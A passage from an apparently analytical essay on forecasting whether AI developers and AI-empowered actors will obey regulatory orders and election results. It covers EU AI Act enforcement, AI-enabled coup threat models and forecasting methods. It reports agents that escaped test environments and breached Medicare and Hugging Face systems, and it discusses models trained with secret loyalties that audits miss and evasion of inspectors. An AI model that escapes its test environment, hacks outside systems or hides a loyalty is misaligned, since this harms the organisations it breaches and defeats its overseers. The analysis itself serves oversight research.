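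These scores probably understate what the companies did, especially on security, because they have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. The scores measure what outsiders can verify, so a forecaster should not treat them as a compliance rate of about 50%.

Vague promises also leave room to argue about timing. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, but critics, including a group of British members of parliament, accused it of breaking the promise.

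Under a policy first published in 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause training or release of more capable models if its safety measures were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic had not announced that the old rule required a pause, so there was no adverse outcome for it to disobey.

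The presidents in Versteeg and colleagues' study likewise tended to amend their term limits before their terms ended. But they usually needed a legislature, a court or the voters to agree, whereas a company can change a voluntary rule on its own. A forecast about such a rule should therefore include the chance that the rule will still exist when it matters. If there is a 60% chance that the rule survives until then, and an 80% chance that the company would follow it if it does, the chance that the company keeps its promise is 48%.

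### The reported request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research into breaking encryption and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Neither company confirmed this. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett 2026).

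On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that both companies had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and reported them to the government. They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods. The statement did not mention a pause, and it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

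That could be a polite refusal, but the companies might have written the same thing if they had quietly narrowed the work as asked. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration did ask for a pause and that it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. Even a flat refusal would not have been defiance, since nobody has reported a legal order.

VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it. If so, developers have faced more adverse decisions than the public record contains. Cases in which a developer quietly complied would be especially easy to miss, because a court challenge would probably attract attention.

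### Delayed disclosure

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of the breach, and so could not act on it, until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

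A delay of about three months is worrying, but it did not violate any known order to OpenAI. It also matters whether the company knew about the incident during those months or discovered it only at the end. OpenAI was quicker to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August the company acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent that breach.

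### Binding outcomes that are now possible

Several new laws set deadlines for reporting incidents or give officials power over models.

| Law | Date | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers |
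| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Independent annual audits from 2028 |

The state fines are small. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and fines them at most $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company the law covers. Under the deterrence model, such a fine would do little to stop a developer that expected to gain from an early release, though bad publicity might deter it.

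California's law makes some voluntary rules harder to ignore, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing a coding model without the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that this one could not. The company can still amend its framework, but it must publish and justify the change.

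The EU's powers are much stronger. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a provider for incomplete or misleading answers, so the replies are already a minor test of compliance.

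Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If the Commission rules against either company, the company can appeal to the EU's courts on that ground without defying the ruling. But an appeal does not normally suspend the decision, so the company would have to obey it during the case unless the judges suspended it.

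## Theory and analogy: actors who can replace people with AI

OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because the company could not run without its staff, and Trump and Bolsonaro could not overturn their defeats without the officials and officers who refused to help. If AI could do those people's work, a loser might not need them. An AI-empowered actor is a person, company or government that uses AI for work that used to need many people's cooperation. Nobody has documented such an actor using AI to override an outcome it lost, so forecasters have no base rate, and the concern rests on argument and historical analogy.

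### How AI could take away the chance to refuse

The idea is older than today's AI systems. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) observed that the debate about autonomous weapons was mostly about war, and asked how authoritarian regimes might use them at home to stay in power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave a much broader version in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and argue in roughly three steps:

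1. AI systems become able to do these people's jobs, so a leader can replace anyone who might say no.
2. Fewer people can then refuse. A small group, or even one person, could attempt something that used to need thousands of helpers.
3. Whoever controls the systems can build loyalty into them. A soldier may feel bound by the constitution, but developers could train an AI system to obey one person, openly or in secret.

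They add that the first people to get the most capable systems might be able to keep them from everyone else for a time.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second step matters. Suppose an actor can refuse to honour an outcome only if ten officials cooperate, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten cooperate is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If AI that always obeys replaces seven of them, only three people can still refuse to cooperate, and the chance that everyone cooperates rises to 73%.

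AI systems might refuse too, but probably not independently. If all seven jobs run on copies of one model, the copies will tend to obey or refuse together. If that model has a 20% chance of refusing, twice that of any single official, the chance that everyone obeys is 0.8 × 0.73, or 58%, which is still well above the 35% when people hold every job.

The third step depends partly on whether anyone could detect a hidden loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that outside audits mostly missed such loyalties in tests, while checks of the training data did better.

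*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that nobody has to plan. States now need their citizens for taxes, labour and military service, which gives governments a reason to consider what citizens want. Members of the security forces can also refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats their families risks losing their support. If AI generates the tax revenue and does the policing, both restraints weaken. Protest, the last resort, might also stop working if the state can predict unrest and shut it down early.

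Elections could continue even as politicians relied on AI systems to draft and carry out laws. A ruler might then comply with every formal outcome because the outcomes no longer threatened anything she cared about. Her compliance record would be as uninformative as the treaty records that Downs and colleagues questioned.

Hadshar thinks the fast and slow versions reinforce each other. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, she argues that people who have lost their economic importance are less able to resist, and that people who can no longer tell what is going on may not notice a power grab. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel (2026) reviewed explanations for the rise of democracy and concluded that the automation of labour threatens democracy most, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger.

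### The loser's calculation, reworked

In the original example, complying was worth 36 and fighting 30. Suppose AI raises the loser's chance of winning a fight from 0.5 to 0.8, since fewer soldiers and officials can defect, and lowers the cost from 20 to 10. Fighting is now worth

0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70,

against the same 36 for complying, so the loser fights. The margin is large. The loser would comply only if the chance of winning fell below 46%, or if giving up office came with a retirement worth at least 34, about a third of the value of office itself.

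AI could also help the people trying to hold the loser to the result. It might help citizens check thousands of tally sheets overnight, rivals organise, and judges notice that an agency has missed a deadline. If this cuts the loser's chance of winning a fight to 0.3, fighting is worth only 20 even at the lower cost, and the loser complies. Similarly, in the earlier example of a government that has lost in court over a policy worth 10, raising the chance that voters notice the evasion from 20% to 60% raises the expected loss from 6 to 18. That is more than the policy is worth, so the government does better to comply.

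Equal access to AI protects compliance only if the cost of fighting stays high. Suppose the two sides' advantages cancel out and the chance of winning stays at 0.5, but the cost falls to 10 because machines do more of the fighting. Fighting is then worth 40, slightly more than the 36 from complying.

AI could also reduce the value of complying. A loser who expects the winner to use AI to entrench himself has less hope of returning to power. If the chance of returning drops from 0.4 to 0.1, complying is worth 9, and the loser would fight even at the original odds and cost. A loser with no AI could therefore resist because he fears how the winner will use it.

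### A model of automation and repression

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) presents the most developed formal model. It has capital owners and workers, and the workers may revolt. Each worker knows only roughly how strong the regime is, and a revolt succeeds if enough workers join.

On its own, automation makes the owners less safe. The regime's chance of survival is the ratio of labour's share of national income to capital's share, divided by a number for how much workers would gain from a successful revolt. If that number is 3, the chance of survival falls from 50% to 22% when automation cuts labour's share from 60% to 40%.

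The owners can respond by redistributing income or by repressing the workers. Redistribution has to grow as automation advances, but repression costs a fixed share of output, so more automation makes repression more attractive to them. Historically, the Mexican state repressed miners who feared displacement, while American authorities answered the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 with new ways of compensating workers.

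The part of the model most relevant to compliance covers a democracy in which workers are the majority and vote for the highest tax they can collect. The owners can accept this outcome or overthrow the democracy. Once nearly all income goes to capital, they compare what they would keep in each case. Suppose repression costs 40% of output and has a 5% chance of failing. The owners would then expect to keep 0.95 × 0.60, or 57% of output, after a coup, so they prefer one if the tax is above 43%. If AI halves the cost of repression to 20% of output, they prefer a coup if the tax is above 24%.

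Acemoglu and colleagues mention cheaper surveillance as a reason to expect that kind of fall, but do not include it in the model. The model treats the owners as a single group that can agree on a coup, and it assigns repression a cost but leaves out whether soldiers would carry it out. It therefore takes for granted much of what *AI-Enabled Coups* examines. Acemoglu and colleagues call for systematic evidence on how automation affects politics, and forecasters would need that evidence before using these thresholds.

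### What present models refuse to do

If AI systems replace officials, it matters whether they will refuse orders as some officials do. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user gained power at nobody's expense, and 23.6% of those in which the user took it from others. Within the second group, they refused 13.8% of requests when the loser was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society.

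Many of these requests were fairly ordinary, such as seeking a promotion that would displace a superior, so a low refusal rate is not alarming in itself. Across all the power-related requests, average refusal rates ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% depending on the model. This variation matters more, because someone planning to ignore an election result would choose the model least likely to refuse, or retrain one if they had access to its weights.

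The test is very different from a real refusal to hand over power. Each model received one short message that named no method, and had its reasoning switched off. A model that helps with a vague request might refuse to help with a specific crime, or the reverse. The odds of a model refusing to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which is relevant to automated chains of command. Martorell and colleagues also note that research on people using AI to seek power has so far been largely theoretical.

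### Rulers with oil money

No ruler has yet replaced their soldiers with AI, but historians and political scientists can study rulers who needed their people less for other reasons. One example is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil and little from taxes. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies living off AI revenue would face similar incentives and would stop investing in people whose work they no longer needed.

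*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013) found that oil income helps autocracies survive by lowering the risk that a rival group will seize power and set up a new dictatorship. Oil income also raised military spending, which may deter coups. The analogy predicts that oil would instead help dictators survive by making them less accountable to the public, but after accounting for lasting differences between countries, the paper found that more oil income did not make a transition to democracy less likely.

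This evidence suggests that money that does not depend on taxpayers protects rulers against insiders, who are the people most able to block a refusal to accept a loss. It gives less support to the idea that such money removes pressure for democracy. In *How Oil Helps Dictatorships Survive*, Frantz, Geddes and Wright say the stability may even spare citizens the violence of a collapsing regime, although they note that other research links oil to civil war and gender inequality.

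The comparison is loose in two ways. An oil-rich ruler still has to hire soldiers, so oil lets her buy cooperation but not do without it. The effect of AI could therefore be much larger. The study also covers only countries that were already autocracies. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a democracy that becomes rich from AI would not necessarily follow the path of an oil dictatorship.

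### Loyal guards

Rulers who can't rely on their armies have long recruited guards who answer only to them. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who "counterbalance" the army with presidential guards, militarised police and other separate forces (*6+1 Questions*, Duck of Minerva, 2021). *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups between 1950 and 2017, suggests one reason. Coups succeed more often when the plotters capture the leader, and presidential guards make capture less likely.

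But the guards do not stop people from attempting coups. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin found that counterbalancing raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, apparently because it angers the regular army. Counterbalancing also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into civil war. Powell (2014), in *Trading Coups for Civil War*, likewise found that efforts to prevent coups generally increase the risk of civil war.

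A ruler who starts replacing her soldiers with machines might face the same resentment. Officers who expect to become unnecessary soon have a reason to act against her while they still command troops. The years of partial automation could therefore be more dangerous for her than the years before, and her chance of winning a fight might fall before it rises.

Foreign troops have fewer ties to the people they may have to shoot. When a crowd attacked the Tuileries palace in Paris in August 1792, many French national guardsmen joined it. The king's Swiss Guards fought and hundreds of them died, but the monarchy still fell. One battle can't establish how often foreign troops save a ruler, but it shows that loyal troops can lose, and an obedient AI system could also be too weak to win.

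Guards can turn on their employer too, as the guards of several Roman emperors did. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* raises the same problem for AI, since a plotter has to trust the systems to carry out the coup and cannot easily use people to control them. If the systems have aims of their own, the plotter may be handing power to them.

Dependence on armed supporters can also give a dictator a reason to share power. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) argues that commanders of a professional army can credibly promise to support a dictator who shares power and threaten to oust one who does not, which makes sharing power the dictator's best option. A dictator who no longer needed the commanders because AI could replace them would not have this reason.

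### Why the check might survive

AI mostly shifts an actor's dependence from the people it replaces to the people who supply and run it. The systems need chips, electricity, data centres and engineers. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, and few governments could produce their own. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, and anyone whose plan relied on them would have been unable to proceed.

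These dependencies take effect at different speeds, however. A supplier can cut off a hosted model within hours. Someone who already has a copy of a model and the chips to run it could carry on for years without new deliveries, while a struggle over an election result may last only weeks. States can also pressure suppliers. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department a "warning shot". Anthropic's refusal resembled one a general might once have made, but a government can look for a more willing supplier.

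Other critics doubt that one actor will have AI to itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites an argument that AI is not a natural monopoly, and points out that people will keep the vote and could use it to ban AI from critical sectors or require licences. The first point is a good reason to doubt a chance as high as 0.8. The second is weaker here, because a vote to restrict AI is itself a formal outcome, which a loser empowered by AI might not honour.

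Rulers who replace people with AI could also lose control. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian states may be unable to align or punish advanced AI, while automation leaves more of their citizens unemployed and disaffected. This fits the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which automation without repression or redistribution makes a revolt more likely to succeed.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises the causal mechanisms in two accounts of the gradual version, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power does not by itself show permanent disempowerment, and that one must also explain why the available means of correction fail. This demand is fair, and *AI-Enabled Coups* meets it better than the gradual accounts do, because it identifies the people whose refusal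 now acts as the correction and explains how a leader could do without them.

### Which indicators would weaken

If the argument is right, it changes the weight of several familiar indicators:

| Indicator | Effect of replacing people with AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers likely to defect | Weaker | Fewer soldiers have to obey |
| Staff likely to revolt | Weaker | The company can run without them |
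| Mass protest | Weaker | Strikes cost less, and the state can act earlier |
| Legal exposure | Keeps its force | Prison is just as bad for the loser |
| Dependence on outside suppliers | Keeps its force, perhaps gains | The systems need chips, power and repairs |
| Strength of rivals | Keeps its force | Rivals can have AI too |

An indicator weakens only to the extent that AI has taken over the work. Armies and ministries still consist mostly of people, so for a president who loses an election next year, her generals' loyalty should matter about as much as it did for Bolsonaro. AI may take over the work sooner at an AI developer, because its staff do the kind of work that its systems are learning to do.

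Legal exposure still gives a loser a reason to fight, but it could matter less to whether she does. With a 0.8 chance of winning and a cost of 10, a loser facing prison would fight even if promised the immunity that was enough to make her comply in the original example.

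## Adapting the indicators to AI oversight

If the European Commission restricts an AI model, forecasters will have no earlier decisions under the same law to learn from. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called the Commission's current inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic the first test of the rules. Forecasters therefore have to borrow indicators from elections, courts and other companies, and find the nearest equivalent for an AI developer. The last column of the table rates how easily an actor could appear more willing to comply than it is.

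| Indicator | Evidence for it | Where the evidence clashes | Counterpart in AI | How outsiders can observe it | How easy to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of losing | Theory, court records, company cases | Orbán left office despite a threat of prosecution | Revenue, or a lead over rivals, that the order would take away | Regional sales, release dates | Fairly easy, by playing down a model's importance |
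| Chance of recovering later | Theory | Trump and Bolsonaro resisted although they could run again | Whether a corrected model could return before rivals pull ahead | Terms of the order, rivals' releases | Hard, because it depends on others |
| Past compliance | Company cases, voluntary handovers | The US government's record before 2025 was a poor guide to what followed | Response to equally costly orders | Court files, regulators' notices | Fairly easy, by obeying cheap orders |
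| Clarity of the order | Theory, court records | Judges write vaguer orders in harder cases | A named model, territory and deadline | The text, if officials release it | Hard, though the actor can dispute the wording |
| Assets and executives within reach | Company cases, Clearview | X removed the representative whom Brazil could have arrested | Customers, offices, data centres and managers in the territory | Accounts, company registers | Hard, but the actor can move them later |
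| People or suppliers who must cooperate | Theory, election cases | Venezuela's commanders stood by Maduro | Cloud hosts, chip makers and engineers (engineers matter less as AI replaces them) | Contracts, open letters from staff | Fairly hard, except that an actor can hide copies of a model |
| Prior statements | Election cases | X threatened to defy Brazilian orders in April 2024, then obeyed them until the summer | Promises to comply, claims that the regulator has no power | Court filings, interviews | Very easy |
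| Moves to weaken the procedure before it rules | Term-limit records | Lawful lobbying can look the same | Rewriting a safety framework, limiting auditors' access | Lobbying registers, old versions of policies | Easy to hide |
| People who would notice and object | Theory, court records, experiments | Venezuelans saw the fraud but could not remove Maduro | Users, rivals, auditors, whistleblowers | Whether outsiders can test the model | Fairly easy, by granting access that reveals little |

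The cost of the order and the assets within reach probably deserve the most weight for a company that sells AI models. Several kinds of evidence support both, and assets are hard to fake. The European Commission says the AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. But Clearview's unpaid fines show that a law can cover a company without giving regulators anything to seize.

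An actor's prior statements are more useful when they are hostile, because an actor can promise to comply without intending to. Moves to weaken the procedure look like a good warning sign, but this is untested.

Some of these indicators work poorly for an AI-empowered actor that doesn't need to sell its model. A company or ministry that uses its best system only internally loses little if it is shut out of the European market. In that case, the useful questions are who else could switch the system off and whether the actor has a copy it can run on its own chips.

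### Writing a conditional question

A conditional question needs a condition and an outcome that different people would judge the same way. "Will the company defy Brussels if it is punished?" is too vague about both. A better version is "If the Commission requires a provider to restrict a general-purpose AI model in the EU before the end of 2027, will the provider do what the decision requires by its deadline?"

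The condition has to follow the law's wording closely. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, officials "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for ignoring such a request. A question that mentions only an "order" could therefore cause a dispute about whether the condition was met.

The condition should also cover urgent interim measures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. A provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine, but an interim measure could come with much less warning. Forecasters should therefore write the question and record the indicators now. They also need the model's release date, because full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models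 on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The answer must also be public. Bright Line Watch describes a question about merger approvals that Metaculus annulled because it misstated the roles of two agencies and depended on non-public information. The Commission may keep parts of a decision confidential, so the question should include a fallback, such as a public statement by the Commission that the provider has complied.

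Forecasters must also choose which indicators to ask about. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three highly skilled forecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction. They asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would change the person's estimate, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of the extinction risk. By their estimates, among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Nobody can check these eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds until the questions resolve.

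Under this method, the most useful indicators are both likely and informative. Suppose the chance of refusal is 10%. A chief executive's announcement that the company will refuse might raise the forecast to 80%, but if it has only a 1% chance of happening, the expected change in the forecast is about 1.4 percentage points. A court challenge to a routine request for documents might raise the forecast only to 20%, but if it has a 30% chance of happening, the expected change is 6 points, partly because its absence would lower the forecast to just under 6%. The court challenge is therefore about four times as useful to watch.

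Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) puts four of the extinction indicators into conditional pairs. Forecasters give one probability for the final outcome if the indicator occurs and another if it does not. If the two probabilities barely differ, the indicator is not worth tracking.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases that supplies the base rate. The most relevant features to match are who enforces the outcome, how much it costs the loser, and whether the loser has assets within reach. Matching all of them leaves very few cases:

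- OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed all three of the binding orders described earlier, but those orders were mild or short.
- Adding Clearview and DeepSeek gives one or two refusals in five, depending on how one counts DeepSeek. Clearview, however, had almost nothing in Europe to lose.
- Judges found violations in about 12% of the lawsuits in which they had blocked the second Trump administration, but a government controls its own enforcers and a company does not.

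A forecaster can reasonably start somewhere between these rates and should say why. Training in this kind of reasoning seems to help. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training on reference classes and other topics improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in a four-year forecasting tournament.

How a case reaches a decision also affects the rate. Before requesting a measure, the Commission can negotiate with a provider and make the provider's commitments binding, so the most cooperative providers may never face a restriction. Suppose 18 of 20 providers under investigation would obey a restriction and two would refuse. If 14 of the 18 settle first, the Commission restricts the other six providers' models, and a third of those providers refuse. Selection in elections has the opposite effect because it hides likely refusers.

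### Combining indicators without counting them twice

A likelihood ratio is an indicator's frequency among actors that refuse, divided by its frequency among actors that comply. To use it, you turn the probability of refusal into odds, multiply by the ratio and turn the result back into a probability. You can repeat this for several indicators only if each adds new information.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The two-headed coin is twice as likely to land heads, so the chance that it was drawn is 2/3. If two forecasters both report 2/3 because they saw the same flip, the combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw separate flips of the same coin, it is 4/5. The reports are identical in both cases,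 so you have to find out whether the forecasters saw the same flip before you can combine them correctly.

A company's court filing and an interview in which its chief executive repeats the same argument are effectively one piece of evidence. If each has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a forecaster counts both, a 10% chance of refusal becomes 50%. Counting the argument once gives 25%. How much a company stands to lose and how strongly it resists auditors also overlap, because companies with the most to lose have the most reason to keep auditors out. Forecasters can group indicators that share a cause and use only the most informative one in each group. Alternatively, they can estimate the second indicator's likelihood ratio only among cases that already show the first.

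The same issue arises when combining people's forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends averaging them when the forecasters have mostly the same evidence, and moving beyond the average when their evidence differs. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, tested an adjusted average of this kind on 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people. The method gave more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated often, then raised the odds to the power of 1.5, which turns 70% into 78%. This simple method ranked events more accurately than two kinds of statistical model that used additional information about the forecasts.

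Making the combined forecast more extreme could be a mistake when forecasting refusal. Little's correction for political scientists' pessimism lowers a 70% forecast to 41%, while Martin's method would raise it. Martin also excluded conditional questions, so the method's good result may not carry over to them. When experts have read the same few news reports, the plain median of their forecasts is a safer starting point than a more extreme figure, and their past errors should determine any correction.

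### An illustrative forecast

All the probabilities in this example are invented. The Commission is considering whether to restrict a model from a large AI provider with many European customers. "Refusal" here means any failure to do what the decision requires by its deadline, unless the Commission extends the deadline or a court suspends the decision.

1. The forecaster starts with a 10% chance of refusal if the Commission restricts the model. The odds are 1 to 9.
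2. The provider has argued publicly that the AI Act does not cover its conduct. Suppose 60% of refusers make this argument and 20% of compliers do. The likelihood ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 9, and the chance of refusal rises to 25%.
3. The provider earns a lot of its revenue in Europe. Among providers that have made the same argument, suppose this is true of 40% of refusers and 80% of compliers. The ratio is 0.5, the odds become 1.5 to 9, and the chance falls to about 14%.
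4. The forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the Commission will restrict the model at all. The chance that it does so and the provider refuses is 0.20 × 0.14, or about 3%.

The forecast depends heavily on the starting rate. With the same evidence, a starting rate of 5% gives a forecast of about 7%, and a starting rate of 20% gives 27%. A forecaster should therefore publish the starting rate with the forecast, so readers can substitute their own rate.

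The chance of a restriction is hard to judge in the real inquiries. Stanciuc reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the escaped agents had hit any EU-based organisations, and that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Restricting a released model would address either problem only indirectly.

The question also needs rules that separate different responses:

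| Result | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Compliance | The provider does everything the decision requires by the deadline, even if it also appeals |
| Appeal with suspension | A court suspends the decision before the deadline, and the forecast is void |
| Delay | The provider misses the deadline without an extension, but complies later or says it is still trying to |
| Evasion | The provider says it has complied, but within two years the Commission or a court finds that it had not, for example because it offered the same model under another name |
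| Open defiance | After the deadline, the provider says it will not comply, or offers the model for another 90 days without complying or promising to |

If several rows fit, the lowest one counts. The window is two years because evasion takes time to establish. With a one-year window, Apple's response to the App Store injunction would have counted as compliance, since the judge took more than 15 months to hold the company in contempt.

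The forecaster can then split the 14% among the last three rows, perhaps 8% for delay, 5% for evasion and 1% for open defiance. The track records of companies and governments support putting most of it on delay and evasion.

### How little a clean record proves

An AI developer might point out that it has never refused an order. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive a formula for what such a record can rule out, which they wrote for small medical trials with no harmful side effects. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below

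1 − 0.05^(1/n),

where n is the number of cases. With 20 comparable orders and no refusals, the limit is about 14%. If the true rate were 14%, a run of 20 without a refusal would still happen about 5% of the time. This is an upper limit, so the most likely rate is lower, but the record alone cannot exclude it.

With only three orders, like those OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of defiance is 63%. A developer would need to obey 59 orders without defying any to bring that limit below 5%, and no developer is likely to face that many serious orders soon.

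Even these limits hold only if the cases are independent and as demanding as the next order. Twenty orders to the same company under the same chief executive provide less information than 20 orders to different companies.

The count also has to be complete. *Missing data as data* compares two cities where nobody has reported a burglary in a survey. In one city 99% of people answered, and in the other only 10% did, so the lack of reports is much more reassuring in the first. The record of AI oversight is more like the second city's, since the American government has reportedly kept some of its decisions secret.

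### Why a conditional forecast does not show cause

A forecast can correctly predict what will follow an order without showing what the order will cause. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (dynomight) gives the example of a market on the war in Ukraine, played for points. It implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone, and 5.4% if it did not. The no-fly zone might have raised the risk by causing clashes between aircraft, or declaring one might have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to escalate in other ways.

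The same confusion could mislead a regulator. Suppose forecasters give a 14% chance that a provider will refuse to comply if the Commission restricts its model, and a 4% chance that it will break its commitments if the Commission accepts a settlement. The Commission would mostly restrict the models of providers that had already rejected a settlement, so the difference would not show that restrictions provoke resistance. Those providers might also break a weaker settlement if the Commission offered one.

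Companies that voluntarily pledge to comply may comply more often than companies that refuse, but forcing the companies that refuse to sign a pledge would not necessarily change their behaviour. Pledges would still help predict compliance as long as signing remained voluntary.

One solution from dynomight is to make some decisions at random, so that nothing about the actor affects which treatment it gets. A regulator could not fairly restrict models at random, but it could randomly choose which providers to inspect first and compare how quickly the inspected and uninspected ones met later deadlines. With so few large developers, this experiment would still take years to produce a clear result.

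### Actors who game the indicators

Publishing an indicator gives actors a reason to fake it. Suppose 80% of compliers and 40% of refusers promise in advance to obey. A promise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for refusal, which lowers a 10% chance of refusal to about 5%. Once companies learn that regulators relax after a promise, 80% of refusers may make one too. The ratio would then be 1, so a promise would no longer be evidence either way, and a forecaster still using the old ratio would estimate about 5% when the true chance is 10%.

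Indicators are harder to game when they burden actors who plan to refuse more than actors who plan to comply. For example, a provider could pay a large deposit that it loses if it misses a deadline. A provider that intends to comply gets the money back, so the deposit costs it little.

A provider might also give inspectors a better-behaved version of its model, or watch what they test and fix only that. The Commission's procedural regulation tries to prevent this. Officials can ask for the same access as the provider's own employees, including to the files that contain the trained model, and can make the provider turn off any logging that would record what they do. These powers protect tests of the model, but they don't show whether the company would obey an order to withdraw it.

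If regulators rely on forecasts, people can try to manipulate them. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some markets whose prices determine a decision, even a trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting a worse option chosen. A provider facing a restriction has a very large stake, so a regulator should not let a market price determine whether the restriction is issued.

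### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can make refusal more likely. If a respected website gives a 60% chance that a provider will refuse, the Commission might rush out a harsher measure, and the provider might respond by moving its staff and computers out of reach. Cloud companies and employees might also conclude that refusal is normal and go along with it.

A forecast can also prompt officials to prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose forecasters correctly give a 30% chance of refusal, and officials respond by arranging with cloud companies to block the model if necessary. If this cuts the chance to 10%, the provider will probably comply, and the forecasters will then score worse than if they had said 10%, even though their warning reduced the risk.

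Forecasters can reduce this problem by including the expected response in the condition, for example "if the Commission restricts the model and has no agreement with its hosts". They can also give regulators an early forecast privately and publish it after the deadline. The delay would stop the forecast from influencing most other people, but it would also stop outsiders from correcting its mistakes.

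### What regulators could require now

Regulators could make several of these indicators visible before they need them. The European Commission's *Article 91* already allows officials to demand documents by a deadline, and the European Commission's *Article 92* allows them to evaluate models. Some of the measures below might fit within those powers, while others would probably need new rules:

- **A public register of orders.** It would list each binding decision, its deadline and the date on which the provider complied. Forecasters would finally have a denominator, and publicity might speed up compliance, as it did in Costa Rica.
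- **A list of hosts and copies.** Providers would tell the regulator who runs each major model and who else could switch it off.
- **Advance notice of changes to safety frameworks.** A company could then not quietly remove a rule shortly before it applied.
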